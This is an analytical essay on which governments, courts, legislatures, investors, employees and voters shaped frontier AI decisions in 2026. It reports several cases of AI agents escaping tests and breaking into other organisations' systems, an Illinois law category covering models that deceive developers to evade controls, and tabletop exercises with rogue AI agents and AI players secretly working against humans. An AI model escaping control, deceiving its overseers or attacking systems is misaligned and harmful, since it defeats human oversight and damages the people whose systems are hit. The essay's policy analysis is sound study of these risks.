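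Three months later the commerce and science ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. According to *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem* (Shivam, 2026), the thresholds for large models include 10^26 operations of training compute, two trillion parameters, and a place in the world's top ten on certain leaderboards. Compute thresholds go out of date as training runs grow, but a top-ten rule moves with the frontier and would cover the best Chinese models for as long as they ranked that high. The draft would also ban exports of AI tools capable of attacking critical infrastructure.

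The draft exempts access through websites, apps and programming interfaces, so foreigners could still use a Chinese model, but its developer might need a licence to let anyone abroad download the weights. Beijing's distinction between using a model and receiving the technology is almost the same one that critics of the US government's June suspension of Claude Fable 5 said the law already made.

On October 22, days after the proposal, a social media account affiliated with the state broadcaster said that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration to release models openly and license them overseas. ChinaTechNews.com's *China won't stop its AI from going global* (2026) notes that people abroad were already using DeepSeek's models. The registration was probably meant to reassure them. Thorbecke, in *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)*, thinks Beijing was making clear that it could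 cut off the supply of models, though it was not doing so.

Several companies then became more cautious. Ding and Anderson report in *Chinese AI firms scale back cyber capabilities amid proposed export ban* that Alibaba launched its latest flagship Qwen model without publishing the weights, and that Tencent and Moonshot reduced the hacking abilities of new models. DeepSeek announced that it might withhold the weights of a model that reached a dangerous level of ability, unless its own analysis showed a margin of safety. This was a considerable change for the industry. Nine leading Chinese companies had published safety test results for only 3.6 percent of 857 models, according to a SemiAnalysis study cited in the Bulgarian article *И в Китай се разтревожиха за безопасността*.

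The timing suggests, but does not prove, that the draft influenced these decisions. Alibaba had kept some of its largest Qwen models closed before, and a company that sells access has a commercial reason to withhold weights. Tencent's chief AI scientist, Yao Shunyu, also said publicly that models were approaching the point where they could do real harm. If Beijing forbids open release of the best Chinese models, it would affect people around the world who rely on them for free weights only months behind the frontier.

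### Central control or local and corporate autonomy

Scholars disagree about how much of this comes from the central government. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (Tran, 2026), a study of states caught between the United States and China, calls China's model state-led, with selective room for private innovation. The political scientist Jinghan Zeng argued in 2021 that the image of a national command is misleading because local governments and companies pursue their own interests and use the central AI plan to justify them.

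The legal scholar Angela Huyue Zhang offers a way to reconcile these views in *High Wire* (2024). She describes regulators who leave technology companies alone for long periods, then crack down abruptly when the top leadership becomes concerned. Companies in such a system have real autonomy but cannot rely on keeping it.

The record since 2025 fits Zhang's account best. DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund rather than a ministry's plan, and cities compete for AI companies by subsidising their computing power, which supports Zeng. But when the leadership cared about a sale or an import, as with Manus and the H200, no city or company could overrule it. Companies seem to choose what to build, and the central government can forbid particular things they want to do with it.

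### The US-China dialogue on AI

After Trump hosted Xi at the White House in September 2026, the two governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements. The statements are almost identical, but the White House called the technology "super intelligence" and promised the next exchange "by November", while China's State Council called it AI and said "in November".

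On November 10, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described a more ambitious agenda, in which he expected the US and China to share good practice for testing advanced models before release and to keep human judgment in command of the technology, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such cooperation could be useful even between rivals, since neither gains if the other loses control of a model.

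Trump and Xi met again for an hour in Shenzhen on November 19. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) cites both Bessent, who said AI "should not be allowed to be autonomous for major military actions", and Xinhua, the Chinese state news agency, which reported only that Xi had called for preventing security risks and keeping AI under human control.

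If Bessent's version is right, the agreement goes further than the one President Biden and Xi reached in November 2024, which covered only the decision to use nuclear weapons. But neither country can easily check whether a human in the other's command centre made a decision or merely approved what a machine proposed.

The dialogue has not visibly restrained either government. The new US rule on rented computing power took effect on the day of the Shenzhen meeting, and Bessent said the United States would keep restricting advanced chips. Veja's *O pedido de Xi Jinping aos EUA* reported that in Shenzhen Trump also rejected any "globalist" regulation of AI, and that the two sides had yet to settle the details of the incident channel. The channel would be tested only in an emergency, so a lack of results by December is weak evidence about whether it will work.

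### The European Commission's powers over general-purpose models

The EU's AI Act has imposed duties on developers of general-purpose models since August 2025, but the European Commission, the EU's executive, could not enforce them until August 2, 2026. All developers must document their models, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training content. Those whose models pose "systemic risk", which the law presumes when training used more than 10^25 operations, must also test for dangerous abilities, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. These extra duties also apply to models released under an open licence. Developers of models already on the market when the duties began have until August 2027 to comply.

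The Commission's AI Office can demand information from developers. If that is insufficient, or if its scientific advisers warn of a systemic risk, it can evaluate a model itself and require access to it, including its source code, according to Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*. The Commission can also restrict a model's access to the European market (Stan 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). Fines can reach €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

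On August 24 the AI Office sent its first requests for information, with additional questions for developers of systemic-risk models, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* by Mätzler, a lawyer who represents developers. Arab48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reports that by October the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese.

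The office then asked OpenAI and Anthropic about the agents that had escaped from tests and broken into other organisations' systems. This raised a difficult legal question because the Act exempts research. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes an official who said the Commission would not apply the rules during testing, but they would apply once a model escaped and affected the EU market. *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that the Act may cover models a company never releases publicly. If courts agree, the EU would have authority over the internal use of AI, which neither US nor Chinese rules clearly cover.

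In December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned formal proceedings against both companies that month or in January. A spokesperson said the Commission had only sent requests for information, which are the mildest of its powers. There is no public sign that it has ordered a model off the market or fined a developer under these rules.

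There is little evidence that these powers changed any developer's decisions. OpenAI and Google promised to comply, but they, Anthropic and Microsoft had already signed the voluntary code that sets out how to follow the law. OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the Commission about the summer's incidents, but they did so before August 2. The companies' pauses in August and September followed the same incidents, and the companies attributed the pauses to their own safety concerns. The prospect of a European investigation may have contributed, but American pressure and embarrassment explain the pauses at least as well.

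In practice, the Commission can also do less than its legal powers allow. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff when enforcement began (Stan, 2026, *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*), although it can call on a panel of 60 outside scientists. After the EU fined Google almost $1 billion under a different law in July, Trump threatened "substantial" tariffs (*ЕС получил право проверять модели OpenAI, Anthropic и Google*, 2026). A developer that finds the terms too burdensome can also keep its model out of Europe, as Meta did in 2024 with a model that could process images. The model would then not be sold directly to Europeans, but it would still be in use everywhere else.

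### The case for middle powers

A middle power may still have something that developers need. Switaj and Ping (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Geopolitics*, expect countries to compete over computing infrastructure, data, talent and rules, and point to South Korea's memory chips and Taiwan's contract chipmaking as successes. Other countries could offer capital or cheap electricity. Governments have the most leverage from factories, which nobody can move quickly, and much less from talent, because engineers can take jobs abroad.

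Tran argues that a country trusted by both the United States and China can also gain influence by helping to design the certificates, audits and other procedures that everyone has to rely on. These procedures are necessary because the two countries cannot fully inspect each other's AI systems, and even developers do not fully understand their own. Tran calls such trusted countries technological swing states. They have substantial technical and political capacity but lack the coercive power to impose rules on the whole system, and they gain influence by not committing themselves fully to either side.

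She describes a different strategy for each of her three cases. South Korea delays its commitments and hedges. Singapore cooperates with different powers on different tasks and offers auditing methods that others can adopt. India tries to change what the debate is about, as when it chaired the G20 in 2023 and pushed economic development up the AI agenda.

Tran acknowledges that three cases are a small selection and that she does not offer a full causal theory. Her definition also implies a more basic limit, which is that a state without coercive power can shape a bargain only if someone stronger wants its help. For example, Singapore's audit methods could spread across Asia without affecting whether an American company trains a dangerous model.

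### South Korea

South Korea ought to be well placed to influence advanced AI. Samsung and SK Hynix make most of the world's high-bandwidth memory, and developers could not get enough accelerators without them. If the South Korean government blocked exports of this memory, Micron could not fill the gap for years.

Yet the United States, not South Korea, restricted sales of this memory. In December 2024 it used the foreign direct product rule to limit exports to China, including exports of memory made in Korea. Seoul has never used its position as a supplier to set conditions on American AI. It relies on American protection against North Korea, and an embargo would ruin two of its most valuable companies.

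Tran's best evidence of Korean leverage is a set of US exemptions that let Samsung and SK Hynix supply American tools to their plants in China without a licence for each shipment. After moving to end the exemptions in 2025, the US government granted the companies annual approvals for 2026. That supports Tran's claim that delay buys time, but Washington can reconsider the approvals every year. Tran also counts South Korea's place in the top tier of the AI Diffusion Rule as a gain, but the US government never enforced that rule. Korea has affected the terms on which its companies follow American policy more than the policy itself.

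Taiwan's experience is similar. In September 2025 it announced limits on chip exports to South Africa, in a dispute over the status of its office there, but suspended the limits within days. If Taiwan found it so difficult to use chips against South Africa, which has no role in making them, it would find it much harder to use them against the United States, its main source of weapons.

### The United Arab Emirates

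The United Arab Emirates has capital and energy but no chip industry. In May 2025 Trump and the country's president unveiled plans for a 5-gigawatt AI campus in Abu Dhabi, more than two and a half times the data center capacity OpenAI was using at the end of that year. The Emirati company G42 would build it, and American companies would run much of it. The first large project, Stargate UAE, is a 1-gigawatt site for OpenAI, with partners including Oracle and Nvidia.

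Reuters reported a preliminary agreement that would let the United Arab Emirates import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, with a fifth going to G42 and the rest to American companies. In return, the country promised to invest in American data centers at least as large as those it built at home. The agreement was an achievement for a state that the Diffusion Rule would have placed outside the top tier.

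The chips still needed American licences, which officials withheld for months while they negotiated over the promised investment. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, about a third of its yearly share under the reported agreement. G42 had already removed Huawei equipment to satisfy Washington. So far, the Emirates have changed their own conduct to get chips more than they have influenced American developers.

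Emirati and Qatari money may have had a subtler effect. In a 2025 message to Anthropic's staff that Wired published, Amodei admitted that taking Gulf investment would probably enrich dictators, but argued that the company would find it hard to stay at the frontier without it. He wanted the investors to have no say in the company. The message shows that Gulf capital was valuable to Anthropic, but that investors could not easily use it to gain control. By late 2026 Anthropic could also raise money by selling shares on the stock market.

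A finished campus would give the Emirates stronger leverage, because their government could cut the power to thousands of accelerators or seize them. It would then lose access to spare parts, software and the next generation of chips. The threat would matter most in a crisis, when a developer could not quickly move its work elsewhere.

### How many governments pass the counterfactual test

Only the United States and China are clearly making consequential decisions about advanced AI. American officials changed who could buy chips and, briefly, who could use two of the most capable models. Beijing blocked most H200 chip deliveries and the sale of Manus. Its rules on open weights may matter more than either of those decisions, because they would affect people in countries where it has no authority.

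The Netherlands and Japan have made some consequential decisions about AI, but only on the details of the limits on chipmaking tools. The European Union has not made one yet. It would if it ordered a frontier model off the market and the developer responded by making that model safer everywhere, which might be cheaper than maintaining a separate version for Europe. South Korea and the United Arab Emirates have won better terms for themselves, but no important decision by a frontier developer can be traced to either country.

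This count includes only powers that governments have used. A South Korean embargo on memory chips would slow every leading developer, but the government has held back because of what the country would lose. A few governments could therefore disrupt frontier AI, but only two have changed its course. Those two have mostly decided who gets chips, companies and finished models, and have left the training of new models to developers.

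## Legislatures, courts, investors, employees and users

American states have gone further than the federal government or China in regulating what developers do before they release a model. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws requiring the largest developers to report on the dangers of models that only their own staff can use. China's rules exempt such models, and no federal action in 2026 limited their use. State legislators influence developers without being national security policymakers, as do judges, investors, employees and customers. Their decisions are evidence against limiting the list to developers, chip firms and national security policymakers if those decisions changed what developers did and none of the three groups could easily have reversed them.

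### The state laws on frontier developers

The California, New York and Illinois laws all apply to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, and put most of the duties on developers with over $500 million in annual revenue. These developers must publish and follow a framework for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and must report serious incidents. The California and Illinois laws also protect employees who raise concerns. Illinois was the first state to require independent audits, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The laws also set different deadlines, as The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* explains.

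| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | Illinois (SB 315) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force from | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 | January 1, 2027, but frameworks and audits from January 1, 2028 |
| Time allowed to report a serious incident | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |
| Largest fine for a violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |

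Developers can't easily avoid these laws by leaving the three states, which lawmakers estimate make up about 40 percent of the American AI market (Dougherty, 2026). Developers also operate the same models nationwide, so *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (Davis Wright Tremaine, 2026) calls the three laws a de facto national standard.

Leading developers already did much of what the standard requires. OpenAI and Anthropic had published safety frameworks for years, and they still decide what goes into them. In Illinois, a developer may change its framework if it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days. Under this rule, Anthropic could still have dropped its promise to pause, as it did in February 2026. The fines are also tiny for these companies, since $3 million is about what OpenAI planned to spend on compute every half hour in 2026.

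The Hugging Face attack might not have counted as a reportable incident in Illinois. Three of the law's four categories require a death, an injury or a catastrophe, and the attack caused none of these. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such behaviour. OpenAI's lawyers could have disputed several parts of that definition.

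The confidential reports may matter more than the fines. Every three months, the largest developers must normally send Illinois officials a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. Officials could then learn about a dangerous model before its release, though they would have no power to stop its training. They would probably not get this warning if reporting were voluntary.

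The sponsors of the strongest state laws expected AI to advance faster than governments could respond. In September, *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) called on developers to agree immediately on a way to pace their work that outsiders could verify. The sponsors did not want this to replace government action, but they were asking developers to make the most urgent decision.

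### Attempts to override the states

In July 2025 senators voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI laws from a budget bill, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). President Trump then tried to restrain the states without Congress, through a December 2025 executive order that told the Justice Department to form a task force to challenge state AI laws. The order also made states with "onerous" laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. In March 2026 the White House proposed a national law under which states "should not be permitted to regulate AI development", as quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *White House moves to strip California and other states of AI regulation* (2026).

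This pressure may have worked in Colorado. Elon Musk's xAI and the Justice Department both sued over the state's 2024 AI law. In May 2026, before any court had ruled, the governor signed a replacement based on giving people notice. The privacy group EPIC complained that the replacement removed many important safety and testing requirements, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). A developer and the federal government got much of what they wanted without winning a case. But Colorado had already postponed the law once, so the state might have weakened it anyway.

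In Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a draft in June that would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI. In return, the largest developers would have faced audits every six months and fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026). Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, objected that "three years is a lifetime in AI", according to Keith's *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (2026).

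In July the two members introduced a narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act. After Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, Trahan released an outline of a version that would override only the weaker state laws. Obernolte had not signed on to her changes by December 1, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026).

Democrats will have at least 259 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate from January 2027. They would need about 290 and 67 to override a presidential veto. Trump can therefore block a stricter federal AI law, and Democrats can block one that would override state AI laws. No federal statute overrode those state laws at the start of December 2026, so a deadlock would leave them in place.

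### Courts, attorneys general and the FTC

In September 2025 a federal judge approved a $1.5 billion settlement between Anthropic and authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries. Anthropic also agreed to destroy the pirated files. The settlement changed little about how the company trains its models, because the judge had already ruled that training on lawfully bought books was fair use, and Anthropic had begun buying and scanning printed copies before the authors sued. Congress could change copyright law for future cases, but no security official could have cancelled the settlement. The White House believes such training is legal, but said in March that it would leave the question to the courts.

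State attorneys general may have had more effect on safety. In 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California obtained the terms that give OpenAI's safety committee formal power to halt a release. On November 16, 2026, California's Rob Bonta sued OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. He wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up the profits from them, according to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that he was singling it out over a problem that every major developer has identified.

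Other states have asked for orders that would directly affect training. Eight sued OpenAI in October, mainly over harm to young ChatGPT users. They also want to restrict its development of self-improving models unless it can ensure that the models are aligned with human values, according to Geo News' *OpenAI faces yet another legal challenge* (2026). Tom's Hardware's *California subpoenas OpenAI over rogue AI agents conducting hacking attacks* reports that Florida's attorney general requested a temporary injunction against frontier work without outside oversight. No judge is known to have granted either request. If one did, a state court would have restricted AI development in a way that neither Washington nor Beijing has tried. OpenAI could appeal, but the president could not withdraw a state's lawsuit.

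The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed on September 30 that it was investigating OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies. Such investigations can lead to civil penalties, according to ABC News' *FTC opens probe into safety of AI, including Anthropic and OpenAI* (2026). In October, the FTC subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic for documents about security incidents, safeguards and marketing, according to Engadget's *FTC subpoenas OpenAI and Anthropic following safety failures*.

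The FTC has authority over unfair and deceptive practices, so it is better suited to punishing a company that misdescribes its safeguards than to deciding which models are too dangerous to train. Its chair, Andrew Ferguson, also helps lead Trump's Super Intelligence Force. The inquiry is therefore a weaker example of independent decision-making than the state lawsuits.

### Cloud companies, investors and the Texas grid

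Some of the cloud companies that rent compute to developers also own shares in them. In 2024 the FTC studied Microsoft's partnership with OpenAI and Amazon's and Google's partnerships with Anthropic (Keith, 2026, *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*). In January 2025, FTC staff reported that some of these deals gave the cloud company rights to be consulted or to exercise some control. Some also required the developer to spend much of the investment on the cloud company's services.

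A developer's cloud partner can be powerful. Microsoft's job offer to Sam Altman in 2023 helped force OpenAI's board to take him back, and none of the three groups reversed that result. But no cloud company is known to have used a contract to stop a training run. The largest cloud companies are also hard to separate from chip firms and frontier developers, because they design their own accelerators and Google trains frontier models too.

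Shareholders and directors don't always have the last word. Lau and colleagues recount, for example, that Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive on November 12, 2026, as the board was reportedly preparing to remove him. Nvidia lost about $1 trillion in market value within days. The directors said on November 17 that they did not intend to bring him back, but Trump and Vice President JD Vance pressed them to do so, and Huang was chief executive again by November 23. The directors may also have wanted to reassure investors, so it is unclear how much difference the president made.

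Access to electricity can delay a project even after investors have funded it. On August 3, 2026, Texas governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of every data center waiting to join the state's main grid. The grid operator, ERCOT, immediately stopped approving connections for data centers of 75 megawatts or more, according to National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads*. More than 1,800 projects were in the queue, about 90 percent of them data centers. The queued projects had requested over 474 gigawatts in total, more than five times the grid's record demand.

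Many of those projects would never have gone ahead. In September ERCOT conditionally placed only 204 of them, totaling 66.4 gigawatts, in its top tier. That is still about 35 times the capacity of the data centers OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Abbott also halted environmental permits in September, and officials resumed issuing them in mid-November. The grid pause still appeared to be in force on November 28, and ERCOT's reports were due on December 10.

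*Texas will audit up to 300 projects, mostly data center proposals* (Cobler, 2026) reports that ERCOT had already planned to audit several data centers. Abbott's order therefore mainly changed the timetable and added requirements. *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (National Law Review, 2026) explains that companies may be able to avoid the order by generating their own electricity on site or building in one of about 50 Texas counties outside ERCOT's region. A pause of a few months also leaves existing data centers running.

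But none of the three groups had a quick way to reverse the order. Federal energy regulators have little authority over a grid that lies almost entirely within Texas, and the White House said in March that Congress should not interfere with local decisions about where to put data centers. If several large states did the same for years, governors and grid operators would also count as consequential decision-makers.

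### The "Pacing the Frontier" letter

On July 28, 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a statement, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools needed to pace automated AI research. They did not ask any company to slow down. A copy of the public list made that day shows 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*). A week later there were more than 1,300 (Gottheimer, 2026, *Gottheimer Supports “Pacing the Frontier” Petition, Future of Responsible AI Innovation*).

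*More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta also signed the employees' request. OpenAI's staff had far more leverage in 2023, when they threatened to resign unless the board reinstated Altman. The 2026 signatories made no threat and asked for something only governments could provide, so officials could defeat the request by doing nothing.

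The letter may have made it easier for executives to talk about slowing down. Altman said the next day that he had discussed the need to do so, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed pauses in August, but both had strong reasons of their own after their models broke into other organisations' systems. Trump still called warnings about AI's dangers a "HOAX" in September, ABC News reports.

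### What users allow AI to do

Organisations that use AI decide which tasks to give it and how closely to supervise it. New York City's education department blocked ChatGPT on school networks and devices in January 2023 and dropped the ban that May. OpenAI could not have overruled the ban, but pupils could still use ChatGPT at home and the company had millions of other users. Even when the Pentagon, a much more important customer, refused to use Claude, Anthropic did not accept its terms.

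Individual customers have little influence over models, but together they determine how much AI affects ordinary work. If adoption is as slow as Narayanan and Kapoor expect, customers' choices about using AI could matter more than one frontier developer's lead of a few months over another.

Legislators also set rules for users. A Texas law that took effect in 2026 requires government agencies and health care providers to disclose when they use AI to deal with consumers, according to the Associated Press' *White House urges Congress to take a light touch on AI regulations* (2026). Texas hospitals can still choose whether to use AI. Congress is less likely to override such state laws than those on training, because both the June draft and the FRONTIER Act would leave states free to regulate the use of AI.

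### Voters and election spending

In an NBC exit poll from the November 2026 elections, two thirds of voters said AI would do society more harm than good, according to NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight*. The Daily Caller News Foundation's *So Much For ‘Leading The Future’* reports that 56 percent in the same poll called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote. These results don't show that AI decided the election. Earlier polls had found that voters did not rank AI among their most important issues, according to HR NEWS's *AI Money Went Looking for Kingmaker Power in the Midterms*. The exit poll also combined AI with data centers, which many people oppose because of their electricity bills.

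Gina Hinojosa in Texas and Sherrod Brown in Ohio, both states with many data centers, used opposition to the centers to defeat Republican incumbents, according to Miller, Dahlkamp and Wendler in *Dems made Big Tech a foil — and they couldn’t stop winning*. Hinojosa beat Abbott despite his pause three months earlier. Musk, who controls a frontier developer, spent about $224 million supporting Texas Republicans, but nearly all of their statewide candidates lost.

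People connected to AI companies spent heavily on both sides of the regulation debate. Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* reports the fundraising totals for the two main groups.

| Group or donor | Money for the 2026 elections | Aim or main recipients |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | $125 million raised, at least $54 million spent | Light national rules |
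| Public First | $80 million raised, half from Anthropic; over $63 million spent | Stricter oversight |
| Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, investors | $116 million | Mainly Republicans |
| Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Anna Brockman | $50 million | Mainly Republicans |
| Elon Musk | Over $445 million | Includes $224 million for Texas Republicans |

These amounts overlap because Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans also fund Leading the Future. Not all of Musk's spending was about AI. Direct lobbying costs much less. OpenAI reported spending $1.76 million on federal lobbying in 2024.

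On one interpretation, the companies are capturing the government. Leading the Future spent $8 million to defeat Alex Bores, a sponsor of New York's AI law, in a congressional primary in June. He lost, and other politicians may have taken it as a warning. New York's governor had signed his bill only after legislators agreed to lower its penalties, according to Mondaq's *New York's RAISE Act*, although she also wanted to align it with California's law. If companies can usually get such results, they are helping to make officials' decisions about AI.

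The other interpretation is that companies spend because the government can hurt them. Anthropic had to take two models offline in June, and OpenAI faces lawsuits in many states. This would also explain why the donors became more cautious as the public turned against AI. The two main networks spent $50.7 million on the primaries but put only 5 percent of their direct spending into contested general-election races, according to an Intercept analysis cited by HR NEWS. Brockman backed out of a further $25 million donation in September.

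The election results are poor evidence for the capture theory. Forty-one of the 48 candidates Leading the Future backed won, but many had safe seats, and most in competitive races lost. Public First spent $15 million supporting Bores, nearly twice what the other side spent against him, and he still lost. California's attorney general sued OpenAI even though the state's budget benefits greatly from the AI boom. About half of the $366 billion in AI-related venture capital that came to the state in 2026 was linked to OpenAI and Anthropic, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026).

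Anthropic's donations fit neither interpretation well, because it funded candidates who want to regulate it more. The state laws put the heaviest duties on Anthropic and its largest rivals and spare small developers, which makes it less likely that Anthropic donated to burden its competitors.

AI companies have been most successful when they needed to persuade only one person. Huang won permission to sell the H200 by lobbying Trump, and David Sacks apparently delayed an executive order with a phone call. The companies have done much worse when they needed a majority of senators or voters, so their influence over future decisions may depend on how many of those decisions Congress leaves to the president.

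## Simulation exercises, scenarios and expert forecasts

No president has yet had to respond to a company that claims to have built artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can do any intellectual task as well as a person. Past decisions are therefore a limited guide to who would take charge if that happened. Researchers also study the question through tabletop exercises, in which players take on roles and talk through their response to an imaginary crisis. They also write scenarios and ask forecasters for probabilities.

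### Who gets a role

| Exercise | Roles | Runs | Chip firm among the players |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intelligence Rising | The US and Chinese governments, and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu | 43 | No |
| RAND's Robot Insurgency | Senior US national security officials | 4 | No |
| RAND's Two Moonshots | Advisers to the US president | 6 | No |
| The AI Futures Project's exercise | US and Chinese leaders, frontier developers, the AI safety community, Europe and the AI systems themselves | About 25 before April 2025 | No |

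Nobody played a chip firm in these games. Alphabet and Microsoft design accelerators, but they were played as developers. The game designers assigned the decisions to governments and developers, so the results can't be used to confirm that those two groups matter or that chip firms don't.

Designers choose roles based on what they want to explore. Sentient Futures, a group concerned with animals and AI, adapted the AI Futures Project's exercise for a three-hour game in Warsaw. It kept the governments and frontier developers and added meat producers, makers of alternative proteins, animal advocates, funders and journalists. Including these roles made it almost inevitable that players would conclude that farming companies had some influence over the future.

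### Governments and developers in Intelligence Rising

In *Strategic insights from simulation gaming of AI race dynamics* (2025), Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues draw on the experience of people who ran the game Intelligence Rising over four years. They report that races between players were destabilising, and that governments and companies had trouble aligning their interests. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them hold. Cyberattacks and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

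These patterns suggest that a government's authority over a developer does not guarantee the developer's cooperation. But the facilitators judged whether players' moves succeeded, so their beliefs about AI helped produce the patterns they later described. The games are more useful for showing how an agreement might break down than for estimating how often that would happen.

### What officials lacked in RAND's exercises

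RAND's exercises last two hours, usually have 10 to 16 players, and are set 12 to 18 months in the future. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux et al., 2025) describes one in which a cyberattack on vehicles, drones, robots and infrastructure kills 26 people in Los Angeles. The players advise the president without knowing who is responsible. A week later in the game, they learn that AI agents outside anyone's control carried out the attack and are spreading around the world.

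The players' advice depended mainly on whom they blamed for the attack. They considered an attack by China an act of war, but they wanted China's help in locking down networks if the attacker was a rogue AI. They could not easily treat China as the attacker and also seek its help, so whoever identified the attacker would have narrowed the president's options considerably.

Many players thought the government would need AI developers to help analyse the agents, because most of the relevant experts work for private companies. It would also need information from the owners of the affected networks, and the makers and operators of robots and other machines would have to help shut them down. This finding is more persuasive because no player represented a company, but the designers chose a crisis in privately owned systems, which made some dependence on companies likely.

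Only 17 of the 50 players in the four runs were current or former government officials. The rest were analysts from RAND and other organisations. One run had a single official among its 12 players, so it is weak evidence of how a real meeting of cabinet secretaries would go.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) reports on six runs of a different crisis. Players first learn that China plans to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims that it has reached AGI and asks for direct government support. Players often favoured more investment and looser energy rules, and discussed giving developers access to classified data. The company prompted the main decision in this scenario, and officials needed a way to check its claim before they could decide sensibly.

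Players disagreed about how much to help. Those most worried about falling behind China wanted to speed up American AI or hold back Chinese AI, while players more worried about safety were willing to give up some of the American advantage to reach an understanding with Beijing. The players had the same briefing, so their disagreement suggests that a president's choice of advisers could matter as much as the facts of the crisis.

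Both exercises end with advice to the president, so they cannot show whether a president would follow it or whether a company would obey. They also leave little room for Congress, because RAND designed the series assuming that AGI policy will develop mainly through crises. Girven, writing for RAND's centre on the geopolitics of AGI, says the aim is preparedness and not prediction. The reports therefore list what the government should prepare. For example, *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) proposes better biological surveillance and closer monitoring of how AI spreads.

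### AI systems as players

The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit research group led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, runs an exercise in which one participant plays the AI systems. The AI systems' goals are drawn at random from a set that includes helpful, harmful and mixed ones. The other players may still think they are making the decisions after the AI player has begun to work against them.

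A participant described two variants of the game, each with one unusually cautious and competent government. The humans won easily when it was the US government, which led an international agreement to pause AI, but the AIs won easily when it was China's. The participant thought China had much less leverage than the United States. That view fits the earlier evidence on chips and compute, but it comes from one person's account of two games, and the players presumably knew that evidence too.

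Unlike historians, game designers can apply the counterfactual test directly by starting again from the same point and changing one player's choice. To learn whether chip firms matter, they could run the same crisis many times with a chip firm among the players and many times without one. The result would still depend on the facilitator's rulings. Another participant in the AI Futures Project's exercise complained that the game master only had time to make quick judgments about players' creative ideas.

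### How much repeated games can establish

If an outcome has probability *p* in each independent game, the chance that it never happens in *n* games is

(1 − *p*)^*n*.

An outcome that happens in half of all games would be absent from a series of four games about 6 percent of the time. One that happens in 5 percent of games would be absent from a series of 43 about 11 percent of the time. So even a long series can miss a rare seizure of power, which might be the outcome that matters most.

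Real exercises are less informative than this formula suggests, because runs share designers and often the same kinds of players. RAND also made small changes to the Robot Insurgency scenario between runs. Girven counted 52 runs across nine scenarios and more than 1,400 player hours, and RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of runs in the hundreds. But even a million runs would only give a precise estimate of how often something happens in the game, and nobody knows how closely that matches its likelihood in the real world.

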